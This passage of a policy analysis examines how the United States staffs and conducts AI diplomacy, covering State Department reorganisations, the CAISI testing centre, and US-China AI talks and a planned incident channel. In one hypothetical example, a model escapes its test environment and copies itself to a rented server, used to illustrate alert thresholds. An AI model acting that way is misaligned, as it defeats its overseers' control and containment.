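When the State Department's nuclear arms control talks with Moscow stopped, no other agency took them over, and envoys raised the subject only briefly. In February 2026, during talks in Abu Dhabi, American and Russian representatives reportedly discussed keeping to New START's limits for another six months, but only the Russian side confirmed it.

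The US withdrawals from international organisations in January 2026 also did not move the work elsewhere. Officials can still discuss climate or cyber policy with one government at a time, but they need more meetings to reach the same number of countries, and the organisations will write their rules without the United States.

Official diplomacy changed form for much of this period, so counting only treaties exaggerates the decline. The losses since 2017 are mostly real, and most resulted from leaders' decisions. The number of American diplomats had nothing to do with Trump's failure to answer Putin's offer or China's refusal to hold a second nuclear meeting. A government that had kept ACDA could restart talks faster, but only once leaders wanted them.

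### The growth of unofficial talks

Nobody registers track 2 dialogues, so there is no reliable count, but the examples suggest that their number has grown considerably. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, the main US-Soviet ones were the Pugwash conferences (from 1957) and the Dartmouth Conferences (from 1960). Founders Pledge alone lists six grants or projects that support dialogues with Chinese participants, two of which also include Russians. Those dialogues cover AI, the overlap between AI and biology, nuclear weapons and risks in space.

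Unofficial "track 2" talks have grown partly because official channels were lost. Someone who can't raise nuclear weapons with a Chinese official may be able to raise them with a retired Chinese general. But track 2 also grew because private money became available and because companies and universities know more about the newest technologies than governments do. Its growth doesn't prove that official talks have declined, since Pugwash, a track 2 forum, flourished alongside official arms talks.

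These dialogues can supply information that governments hide even from their own people. Matthew Evangelista, a historian of Pugwash cited by Founders Pledge, found that Soviet moderates had to rely on foreign contacts for basic figures on the military balance, and that this later helped them win arguments under Gorbachev. Founders Pledge also suggests that more contact between scientists might have weakened the Soviet belief that American biological defence research was a cover for weapons. This is speculative, because the Soviet Union built a huge biological weapons programme after signing the treaty that banned it, and it isn't obvious that a few visits would have changed its leaders' minds.

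Claims made in unofficial ("track 2") talks also need checking. In one nuclear dialogue, Chinese delegates assured the Americans that China would not make nuclear threats over Taiwan. Founders Pledge, which had recommended a grant for the dialogue, warns against taking this assurance at face value. Intelligence agencies can compare such claims with other evidence, but only if someone passes them on. For this reason, Founders Pledge thinks track 2 groups need close links to officials to be effective. Dismissing the officials who follow a subject therefore makes unofficial talks on it less useful too.

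Some tasks require a government, however good the unofficial dialogue is. Think tanks could have designed New START's system of inspections and notifications, but they could not have given inspectors access to military bases. Under the treaty, American and Russian inspectors visited each other's missile, submarine and bomber bases more than 300 times, and the two governments exchanged over 25,000 notifications about the location and status of their weapons.

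## How many US officials work on AI diplomacy, and what explains the number?

The US government publishes no count of the officials who work on AI diplomacy. Judging by the few offices with known staff numbers, probably dozens do it full-time. The number is low because administrations have repeatedly created and broken up the offices that handle AI, and because the State Department dismissed specialists in 2025. The department's overall size explains little of it. The authority to negotiate with China has moved to the Treasury and the White House, which have few AI experts.

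### The State Department's AI offices

The State Department's technology offices grew out of its work on cyber security. It set up an office for cyber issues in 2011, and in 2019 it told Congress it wanted a full bureau for cyber security and emerging technology. The planned bureau would have had 80 staff and a budget of $20.8 million, according to the Arms Control Association. GAO objected that the department had not consulted other agencies or backed the design with evidence, and the Biden administration drew up a different plan.

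That plan produced the Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy (CDP), which opened in April 2022 under an ambassador-at-large who reported to the deputy secretary of state. *Cyber Diplomacy* (Love-Grayer, 2025), a GAO director's testimony to Congress, has the best staffing figures. CDP had 108 positions and a budget of about $24 million in both 2023 and 2024. Those positions made up about one in 250 of the department's American staff. CDP's policy units dealt with telecoms networks, cyber attacks and internet freedom, so only some of the 108 can have spent much time on AI.

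In January 2023 the State Department added an Office of the Special Envoy for Critical and Emerging Technology, which reported directly to the Secretary and covered AI, quantum computing and biotechnology. It was the nearest thing the United States has had to an office for AI diplomacy. Seth Center joined as deputy envoy to build it, according to OODA Loop's *The State Department Launches the Office of the Special Envoy*. The acting envoy jointly led the American side at the Geneva talks with China in May 2024. But the office was small. The department fired all five of its civil servants in July 2025, Cybersecurity Dive reported, while an unknown number of Foreign Service officers remained.

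CDP officials had told GAO that the two offices overlapped on AI, so there was a case for merging them. In April 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio moved CDP from the deputy secretary's office to the under secretary for economic growth, as Nextgov/FCW's *State Department moves cyber and intelligence bureaus under agencywide reorg* reported. Senator Angus King, who had co-chaired the commission that first recommended the bureau, warned that a focus on economic issues would weaken CDP's authority on national security.

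CDP was supposed to grow after the move by absorbing the special envoy's staff and an office for scientific cooperation, including AI specialists and quantum scientists with doctorates. But the layoffs of July 2025 largely eliminated both offices before CDP could absorb them, a former official told Nextgov/FCW (*State Department cuts hit cyber diplomats doing international engagements*).

CDP lost between 9 and 11 people in those layoffs, or about a tenth of its positions. That was slightly more than the share of the department's domestic staff who got notices, about 8 percent. The team that dealt with individual countries and regions lost five of its eight people. The department also divided CDP's work among several offices, which was a bigger change than the layoffs.

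| Work | Office in early 2025 | Office after the reorganisation |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber attacks and rules for state behaviour | CDP | Bureau of Emerging Threats |
| Internet governance, technical standards, digital economy | CDP | CDP |
| Cyber security aid | CDP | CDP |
| Strategy and communications | CDP | Economic under secretary's staff |
| Internet freedom | CDP | Mostly the public diplomacy under secretary's staff |
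| AI, quantum and biotechnology strategy | Special envoy | Security risks to Emerging Threats |

A department spokesperson said that many of the offices it was closing had outlived their purpose or duplicated others. Chris Painter, the top American cyber diplomat from 2011 to 2017, called the changes "short-sighted and illogical" and predicted turf wars. In March 2026 a former cyber diplomat gave a similar warning in Inside Cybersecurity's *State Dept.’s new Bureau of Emerging Threats may conflict with existing structure*. The department did not combine the overlapping offices, which weakens the spokesperson's argument. Two offices shared most of its AI work before the reorganisation, and at least three parts of the department handle it now.

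The State Department formally launched its Bureau of Emerging Threats in March 2026. Security Today's *State Department Launches Bureau of Emerging Threats* (2026) lists five offices, for cybersecurity, critical infrastructure, disruptive technology, space and threat assessment. AI probably belongs mainly to the disruptive technology office. DiNanno (2026), the under secretary who oversees the bureau, told the Senate in *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department* that it leads the department's work on AI-related threats to national security. It also handles satellites and undersea cables. DiNanno described its AI work as promoting American AI security abroad and punishing adversaries who misuse AI. Neither is the same as negotiating with those adversaries about dangers both sides face. The department has published no headcount for the bureau.

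The other two are CDP and Jacob Helberg, the economic under secretary, to whom CDP now reports. Helberg runs Pax Silica, an initiative on AI supply chains that began with a declaration signed by the United States and six other countries in December 2025, according to the Hudson Institute (2026). There is no public count of Helberg's staff who work on AI or of the people left in CDP.

The department's arms control staff could be a fourth. Asia Society calls the Bureau of Arms Control, Deterrence, and Stability the natural home for the arms control side of an AI dialogue with China. But the department had merged that bureau into a larger one almost a year before Asia Society wrote this, a sign that even specialists find it hard to keep track of which office does what.

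### Which agencies know about AI, and which can decide

Most of the government's knowledge of frontier models lies outside the State Department. The table draws mainly on Asia Society's map of the agencies.

| Agency | What it knows | What it may decide |
|---|---|---|
| State Department | Foreign governments, treaties, arms control | Negotiates and concludes agreements |
| Treasury | Trade, finance, sanctions | Leads the AI talks with China for the president |
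| National Security Council staff | The positions of all the security agencies | Coordinates them, but the president decides |
| National Cyber Director | Defence of computer networks | Coordinates cyber policy and helps manage CAISI |
| CAISI (Commerce) | Testing of frontier models | Recommends, and tests only with companies' consent |
| Export control officials (Commerce) | Chips and other sensitive technology | Can restrict exports, including access to models |
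| National Security Agency | Secret cyber operations, with strong AI expertise | Helps assess models' cyber abilities |
| Energy Department | Nuclear weapons, and secret tests of models | Evaluates risks but does not control releases |

The Treasury leads on China because the AI dialogue grew out of trade negotiations, which President Trump had assigned to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Economic officials also handled the September 2026 talks on an AI channel, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026). Bessent has a long-standing interest in AI and, more importantly, Trump's confidence. But the Treasury has traditionally done little on AI, and Asia Society expects the department's small staff to struggle to coordinate all the agencies that want a role.

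The National Security Council staff had a larger role under President Biden, when its senior director for technology jointly led the Geneva delegation. In October 2026 Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's work on AI (Duster 2026, *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*) and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Its members include Bessent and Vice President JD Vance (Carter 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The force might settle some of the rivalry between agencies, although Clayton already has the intelligence agencies to run.

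Federal offices compete for influence over AI policy. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross had a major part in drafting the June 2026 executive order on testing frontier models. Asia Society calls this a "power play" by an office whose expertise is in protecting networks from hackers and ransomware. The National Security Agency has much more technical skill and influence, but as an intelligence agency it is an awkward participant in early talks with China.

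The Energy Department also has experts who would be useful if talks turned to weapons of mass destruction, which both governments have named as a risk in official documents. Since April 2024, its nuclear security agency and national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models in a top secret setting to see whether the models could help someone build nuclear or radiological weapons. Asia Society says no other part of the government had regularly run classified tests on frontier models.

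Only the export control officials have used binding legal power over a model. In 2026 they ordered that foreign nationals be denied access to Anthropic's Fable 5 because they feared adversaries would get around its safeguards. Asia Society points out that such orders may push other countries towards Chinese models. If so, one order from these officials, who are not diplomats, could affect American AI diplomacy more than a year of meetings.

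### CAISI's money and staff

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has more experience testing frontier models than any other part of the government. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI have agreed to let it evaluate their advanced models. In 2026 the administration renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though much writing about it still uses the old name.

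Congress gave the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). That is less than half of CDP's old budget, and the systems CAISI tests cost billions of dollars to train. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick replaced the US AI Safety Institute with CAISI, he promised in the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* to use the department's "vast scientific and industrial expertise". The center gives no staff number on its official page, and ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) calls it "tiny". NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invites guest researchers as well as job applicants, so the center can supplement its own staff with people from elsewhere.

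A bill that the House science committee approved in June 2026 would authorise $20 million a year for the center. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called that "insufficient". He proposed amending the bill to authorise $100 million and end the limit on how many "critical technical experts" the center could hire, but withdrew both proposals. He also admitted that nobody yet knew how much money the center needed. Congress would still have to appropriate any money the bill authorised.

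The center has had trouble keeping a director too. In April 2026, the White House forced out Collin Burns after four days, because Burns had worked at Anthropic, which the administration had been quarrelling with. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The head of the center's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), took over as acting director and was still doing both jobs in November. In June, administration officials reportedly told the center to stop publishing its evaluations while they carried out the new executive order. Foreign governments therefore had less American evidence just as talks with China were about to resume.

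In October the White House was planning to bring three of the center's senior officials under Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Some critics worry that closer ties to the White House could lead to political interference in the center's findings, while others think they might give the center more influence and money, according to the Associated Press story carried by ABC News. Both could happen. Foreign governments will care about the center's access to the president, but they will also want to know whether its test results are honest.

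NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* says the center should represent American interests abroad by guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and securing American dominance of technical standards. The page does not list talks with rivals about shared risks among the center's duties. According to Asia Society, the center's officials have not engaged seriously with Chinese AI safety researchers, even when both attended the same international meetings.

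### The expertise-authority gap

Asia Society's analysts call the underlying problem the "expertise-authority gap", meaning that the people who best understand frontier models have no authority to make decisions about them, and the decision-makers lack the means to test them.

Suppose the United States and China wanted to warn each other about any new model that could break into well-defended computer networks. CAISI and the National Security Agency could work out which test scores should trigger a warning, but neither can commit the country to giving warnings. Bessent could make that commitment with the president's backing, but the Treasury has no testers who could tell whether a Chinese proposal set the threshold so high that no model would reach it. It is also possible that nobody would have tested the model in time, because the June 2026 executive order only asks companies to give the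 government up to 30 days of access before release, and they can refuse.

During the nuclear arms talks of the 1970s, the analysts who studied radars and the officials who could approve a limit worked through the same White House committee. AI negotiators could have a similar arrangement without a new agency if someone with the president's authority made the existing agencies take part. Clayton's new force might become such an arrangement, but it was only two months old at the start of December.

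The gap is a convincing description of the government but a less convincing explanation for past failures. Asia Society argues that the Geneva channel lapsed mainly because generalist diplomats and National Security Council staff ran it. But one of the two leaders of the American delegation ran the State Department's specialist technology office, and Helen Toner thought the delegation included some of the country's best AI policy people. Biden also remained in office for eight months after Geneva without a second meeting. More engineers might have improved the talks, but there is little sign that the talks ended for lack of them.

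### How much do diplomats know about technology?

American embassies have long had officers for environment, science, technology and health. The National Research Council's *Diplomacy for the 21st Century* (2015) used 2014 data to count them by post, and found 96 full-time and 223 part-time officers, along with 218 locally employed staff.

| Region | Full-time officers | Part-time officers | Local staff |
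|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 7 | 46 | 43 |
| East Asia and Pacific | 28 | 38 | 41 |
| Europe | 25 | 57 | 61 |
| Near East | 5 | 26 | 19 |
| South and Central Asia | 10 | 25 | 20 |
| Western Hemisphere | 21 | 31 | 34 |

Seven in ten of the officers therefore had other duties. Beijing had nine full-time officers, more than all of Africa, while Tokyo, Seoul and Taipei, all important in making chips, had one each. These figures are of little use for judging AI work today, because they are twelve years old and include officers who might spend the week on air pollution or an outbreak of bird flu. But they show that the department can keep specialist positions at many posts when it wants to.

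CDP tried something similar for digital subjects. In 2022 the department began a course on cyberspace and digital policy at the Foreign Service Institute, its training school, according to *Tech Diplomacy, Interrupted*, an essay by a former employee. CDP wanted a trained officer at every embassy by the end of 2024. It trained more than 250 officers between 2023 and March 2025, or roughly 110 a year.

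That pace should have been enough even with officers changing jobs. If each stayed at a post for three years and the department sent them to the right places, it would need to train only about 60 a year to keep one in each of its 175 embassies. The former employee writes that after the course, diplomats sent home more reports on their host countries' technology plans. That doesn't necessarily mean the reports were better. A short introduction could help an officer notice that a draft law would affect American AI companies, or know which question to send to Washington, but it can't teach someone to judge a model evaluation.

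It is unclear whether the course survived CDP's break-up. CDP also paid for fellowships at universities and think tanks. Fellows then had to work at the department for at least three years. The essay's author had won a year-long fellowship starting in August 2025 but, expecting layoffs, withdrew and left the department that June. The author's office closed in July.

The new bureau's leaders come from general diplomacy. Its first head, Anny Vu, previously ran the embassy in Beijing, and two other leaders came from public diplomacy in the Western Hemisphere and work on Afghanistan and Pakistan, according to JNS's *State Department launches Bureau of Emerging Threats*. Experience in Beijing is valuable for a bureau that deals with China, and its leaders do not need to be engineers if they can consult engineers.

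A vacancy notice for the bureau's front office suggests that the State Department was mostly looking for more generalists. The department opened the job mainly to its own career staff. It asked for experience in analysing foreign policy on subjects such as cyberspace, space or AI, and in fixing problems like poor "paper quality control", but not for technical training in AI. This was one front-office job, so others in the bureau may well be more technical.

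### How China and the United Kingdom staff the work

China also divides responsibility for AI among many agencies, and no public source gives a total for its AI diplomats. The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Geneva delegation. The ministry can discuss broad principles, but it lacks the technical staff and rank to direct the agencies that regulate AI. It relies heavily on scholars at Tsinghua University. By 2026, Bessent's counterpart was Vice Premier He Lifeng, who runs China's trade talks with the United States.

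China's equivalent of CAISI is a network of existing institutions called the China AI Safety and Development Association. The network does no testing itself, though some of its members do. China therefore also has a gap between expertise and authority, and it may be further behind than the United States on testing. Its leadership has been more stable. Zhuang Rongwen has run the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main regulator of AI services, since 2018, while CAISI had three leaders between April and July 2026.

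The United Kingdom has built up more technical staff than the United States. Its AI Security Institute says it has more than 100, including former OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees, according to AI Directory, a secondary source. The institute's budget is about eight times CAISI's. Britain's economy is about an eighth the size of America's, so it spends roughly 60 times as much relative to its economy. These figures are for testing, and there is no comparable count of British diplomats who work on AI. But British negotiators can call on a large team of people who have tested the models.

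### Why so few people work on AI diplomacy

The State Department's overall staffing is a poor explanation for the number. Between 2017 and 2024 the department added about 25 times as many American staff as CDP had positions, and in 2025 it was still hiring for other work while it fired the special envoy's civil servants. Money is not much of an obstacle either. CDP and CAISI together cost about $34 million a year, roughly a third of one percent of what the department spends on operations. A tight budget makes it harder to move positions from an old subject to a new one, but a Secretary who wanted 50 more AI diplomats could have found the positions.

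Competition with AI companies matters more, at least for engineers. CDP's ambassador told GAO that competing with the private sector for staff would be difficult, and the former official who spoke to Nextgov/FCW said the specialists lost in 2025 could earn far more outside government. But those specialists had accepted government pay, and the department laid them off. The White House also forced out Burns, who had left Anthropic for CAISI. Britain's institute also competes with AI companies for staff, and it has managed to recruit from them.

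Foreign Service officers change jobs often, which makes it hard for them to build up technical knowledge. Rotation can't explain the losses of 2025, though, because the department fired the special envoy's civil servants, who did not rotate, and kept some of the Foreign Service officers. Career incentives may be a related problem. Two former State Department officials, Schwartz and Wier (2025), write in *One Beneficial Idea in the Trump Administration’s Plans* that country and regional work dominates the department, and that the arms control under secretary will struggle at first to attract the best officers. They expect this to get easier over time, because Rubio's plan gave that under secretary many more aid and security programmes. In 2024, the arms control under secretary had the smallest front office of the policy under secretaries.

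The offices' short lives are much better documented. The special envoy's office lasted about two and a half years before the layoffs gutted it, and CDP stayed intact for just over three. By contrast, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency lasted 38 years. Every reorganisation also takes time that staff could have spent working with foreign governments. During the July 2025 reorganisation, a person familiar with CDP told Cybersecurity Dive that its work had "ground to a halt".

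Changes of administration caused some of this, since the Trump administration broke up offices that the Biden administration had created. CDP's first ambassador, Nathaniel Fick, had hoped that bipartisan support would protect the bureau. Congress had also written it into law, and King argued that dividing up its work would contradict the statute. But turnover was nearly as high in 2026, when the president did not change. CAISI lost two directors, and the White House had no AI czar between David Sacks's departure in March and Clayton's appointment in October.

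Split authority explains why the existing experts have little influence better than it explains why there are so few of them. Schwartz and Wier write that presidents of both parties have sent special envoys to lead arms control talks, and that these envoys sometimes ignored the department's own specialists. Officials who expect to be ignored have less reason to stay, so the experts' small number and their limited influence probably make each other worse.

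The government's own policy is at least as important. The Trump administration opposes giving international bodies a role in governing AI, so it needs few people to negotiate global rules. In June 2026 Helberg said the administration was still discussing whether to coordinate with other countries on specific dangers such as cyber attacks and deepfakes, according to Nextgov/FCW's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). Until it decides, the State Department has little reason to hire people for that work.

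## What have US negotiations on AI produced?

The United States has signed one treaty on AI, a European human rights convention, but has not ratified it. Its other negotiations have produced non-binding declarations, supply chain deals, two understandings with China about human control of weapons, and a US-China dialogue with a planned alert line. That dialogue began about a year after the State Department broke up its AI offices, so a shortage of staff did not prevent it. The shortage also does not explain why the United States stays out of most efforts to write global rules, which the Trump administration opposes on principle. But too few staff could still make the dialogue with China fail, because the two governments have not said publicly what would trigger an alert or who would answer one.

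### Talks with China since 2024

| Talks | American lead | Source of technical knowledge | Result | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | White House and State Department technology officials | AI policy officials, with little technical expertise | Exchange of views | No second meeting |
| Lima, November 2024 | President Biden | Little needed | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | Biden left office two months later |
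| Beijing, May 2026 | President Trump and Treasury Secretary Bessent | AI companies, at least in part | Agreement to start talks | Talks four months later |
| New York and Washington, September 2026 | Bessent, then Trump | Not public | A dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | More talks planned for November |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Trump and Bessent | Not public | Human involvement in military decisions, according to Bessent | Another summit due in December |

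According to Fudan University, Biden and Xi agreed to start official talks on AI when they met in San Francisco in November 2023. Delegations from the two countries met in Geneva six months later. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. The two sides issued no joint statement.

In April 2024 the Washington think tank CNAS (2024) suggested a narrower agenda, in which the two governments would share their standards and procedures for testing AI models. These mostly concern civilian products, so CNAS thought the idea politically achievable. In November 2026 Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange such practices. The American testing institute was only a few months old in spring 2024 and may not have had much to share, but that can't explain the whole delay of two and a half years.

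The Lima understanding needed few experts because Biden was asking Xi to match existing American policy. The United States had promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. That promise doesn't address harder cases. For example, if an AI warning system reported incoming missiles and a president had ten minutes to respond, a human would still make the decision, but would rely almost entirely on the software's report. Writing rules for such systems would take people who understand both nuclear command and AI. The two governments announced no work on such rules before Biden left office.

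The United States probably had more AI diplomats in 2024 than before or since. Its AI diplomacy with China that year produced only one meeting and one sentence about nuclear weapons.

### How the 2026 dialogue began

The Trump administration held no official AI talks with China in its first year. It changed course at the Beijing summit in May 2026, where Bessent said the "two AI superpowers are going to start talking", according to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* The Wire China notes unconfirmed American reports that the summit agenda had three AI topics: unexpected behaviour by AI systems, autonomous weapons, and the misuse of open-source tools by groups other than governments.

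The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reported that Bessent did not think the talks would be happening if China were ahead in AI. But Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted talks because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand, according to Asia Times.

Each side's explanation makes that side look good. The models' capabilities are a more likely cause. Anthropic's Mythos was so good at finding software flaws that the Treasury had been working with the 11 largest American banks to patch their systems, and Bessent expected similar advances from Google and OpenAI. The Treasury was consulting all three companies, so Bessent came to the subject with some preparation.

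The talks could help the United States even without an agreement. According to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former officials argued that the talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. China would presumably learn about American weaknesses in the same way.

Expectations for the first round were low. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology policy, thought the two sides would try to agree on basic terms such as the definition of a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*.

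US and Chinese economic officials discussed a channel for communicating concerns about AI on 20 September, according to Euronews' *US and China to seek 'AI dialogue' to communicate shared concerns* (2026). China's commerce ministry described the AI talks as part of the eighth round of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). That round also covered tariff cuts, a trade council, an investment council and the extension of an earlier trade deal.

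Chinese negotiators said the two sides left specific AI questions for November because time had been very short, according to *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. This is one of the few direct signs that capacity limited the talks. More staff would not have given the ministers more time, but lower-level officials could have met beforehand and prepared a text.

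### What the presidents agreed in Washington

*China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the September summit, lists AI seventh. It says the two sides agreed to set up an AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", hold the next exchange in November, and establish a channel for AI incidents. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

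The White House called the same arrangement the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026). The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", CBS News reported, but the Chinese text still says "AI". The different names do little harm by themselves, but a similar disagreement over the term "serious incident" would matter much more.

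*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Analysts who spoke to CBS and the Associated Press still saw value in the summit's new working groups, which could help stop disputes from escalating.

China's foreign ministry led the country's delegation in Geneva but no longer seems to be in charge of the subject. On 8 October a reporter asked its spokesperson, Mao Ning, when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. Mao suggested asking the responsible department, according to Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site. So both governments appear to have moved the talks from diplomats to economic officials.

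### The November talks

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations, a New York nonprofit, that the coming Shenzhen summit would advance the new dialogue. He expected the two sides to discuss testing methods and how to keep "human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The stated purpose was to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. He added that the two countries' interests would not always coincide.

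Six days later, just before the summit, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. The new rules also covered overseas data centres where Chinese customers can rent computing power.

After the summit, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. That would go well beyond Lima, which covered only nuclear weapons. But in a single interview, as reported by AsiaOne, Bessent said at one point that the agreement covered "any military decisions" and at another that it covered only "major military actions". Under the second version, "major" would have to be defined, and a drone that picks its own target might be allowed if the attack were small enough.

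Treasury Secretary Bessent also publicly called some Chinese models "dangerous" and said attackers were using them in cyberattacks, while he was negotiating with China about AI risks. The two are compatible, since governments mostly need arms control with rivals, but describing Chinese AI as a risk makes the technical part of the talks harder.

The two sides had planned another session of the dialogue for November, and on 24 November the Chinese magazine Caixin still described it as due that month. In the accompanying article, Gilad Abiri (2026) proposed that the next subject be what developers must do before releasing a system. Trump and Xi are due to meet in Miami in mid-December, which would be their fourth meeting this year.

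Several analysts think China has gained more from the three summits, since Trump got little from them while Xi's international standing rose (AsiaOne, *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand*, 2026). They were judging the whole relationship, in which AI was a small part.

### What would count as an incident?

Two months after the presidents agreed on the incident channel, public statements had not specified who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Yuyuan Tantian lists further questions: which events a government must report, how quickly, what information it must share, and what happens if it fails to report.

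Suppose an American company finds that one of its models has escaped a test environment and copied itself to a rented server, and shuts the copy down within an hour. A warning to Beijing could help Chinese engineers look for the same behaviour in their own models. It would also reveal what the American model could do, and Beijing might suspect that the escape had been an attack. Without an agreed threshold for warnings, the officials on duty would have to decide during the incident whether to send one.

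Asia Society suggests that the two governments use China's AI Safety Governance Framework as a reference document for their talks. The framework, which a national standards committee updated in September 2025, includes a system for grading risks and covers subjects including cyberattacks, biological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control over AI. The United States is developing its own test for models with advanced cyber abilities under the executive order of June 2026, but that test is classified, so American negotiators might need permission even to describe the threshold they wanted China to adopt.

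Asia Society thinks chemical, biological and nuclear risks may be the easiest place to begin, because neither country wants third parties to get such weapons. Cyber risks are at least as urgent, but each side worries that the other would use what it learned to improve its attacks.

Testing raises a similar problem. Chinese researchers argue that they need access to a model to assess its safety, but people in Washington can easily read this as a request for American technology. One of China's strongest testing organisations, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is also on an American trade blacklist, which would make its participation awkward. Better-staffed delegations could avoid some of these obstacles, for example by comparing test methods without exchanging models, but they could not take the academy off the list.

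### The AI summits

Outside the UN, the main international talks on AI have taken place at a series of summits. Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea followed in May 2024 and France in February 2025, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the UN's telecoms agency. India hosted the fourth in February 2026.

At Bletchley, the United States, China and 26 other countries signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. The American delegation included Vice President Kamala Harris and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, who announced the institute that later became CAISI. In Seoul, the United States and its partners agreed to connect their testing institutes in a network, which first met in San Francisco that November. Technical staff did much of this work, which included testing the same model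 at several institutes to see whether their methods gave similar results.

The Trump administration changed course at the Paris summit, three weeks after taking office. About 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States refused. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that the future of AI was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. Britain did not sign either, but its government's complaint was that the statement was not clear enough about global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

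The United States had people who could have negotiated in Paris. The State Department's AI offices were still intact, five months before the department's large layoffs. But Reuters reported that the American delegation left out staff from the AI Safety Institute, who would have been its best technical experts.

In New Delhi a year later, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, led the delegation and said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." The United States nevertheless signed the summit's voluntary and very general declaration, along with China and more than 80 other governments. The administration appears willing to sign statements that are unlikely to become binding.

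### The United Nations and the European convention

The UN gives a clearer comparison, because the same American mission in New York took opposite positions within two years. In March 2024 it secured the General Assembly's first resolution on AI. More than 120 countries, including China, co-sponsored the resolution, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote. That July the United States in turn supported a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries use AI.

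In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and an annual meeting of governments called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In February 2026 it approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against. An American diplomat called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence".

Staffing does not explain the US no vote, since a yes vote would have required as many diplomats. A larger mission might have persuaded more countries to side with the United States, but it would have argued for the same position. Two American academics sit on the panel despite their government's vote, so the panel still has some American expertise.

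The Global Dialogue is continuing whether or not the United States leads it. Its first session was in Geneva in July 2026, and the second will be in New York in May 2027, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Brookings also notes that company executives now take part in many of these meetings, including the G7 summit in June 2026. American companies may therefore have a say in meetings where their government contributes little.

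The European convention is the most formal agreement on AI that the United States has signed. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened it for signature in September 2024, and the Biden administration signed it that day. It requires governments to ensure that their use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. American negotiators had worked to limit how far it applies to private companies, and it largely exempts national security. It would therefore do little to control the risks that Bessent discusses with China, even if the United States ratified it.

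### China's alternatives

China announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023 and an action plan in July 2025, according to the references in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). It has also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai, which Xi promoted at the 2025 Asia-Pacific summit (APEC). At a July 2026 conference in Shanghai, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the developing world, Asia Times reported.

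Chinese officials want to connect these efforts to the talks with Washington. Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Foreign Minister Wang Yi called on the two countries to "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards". Yuyuan Tantian also wanted the talks to give more countries a voice.

The United States and China disagree about the purpose of the dialogue. The United States wants a private arrangement between the two about specific dangers. China wants that too, but it also wants a leading role in writing rules for everyone else. American negotiators would face this disagreement even if they had more time or technical knowledge.

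China gains some influence when the United States stays away, especially among governments that want training, computing power or cheap models. How much is hard to judge, because a partnership announced at a conference may lead to little, and several of the 28 countries probably also buy American technology.

### Absence by policy

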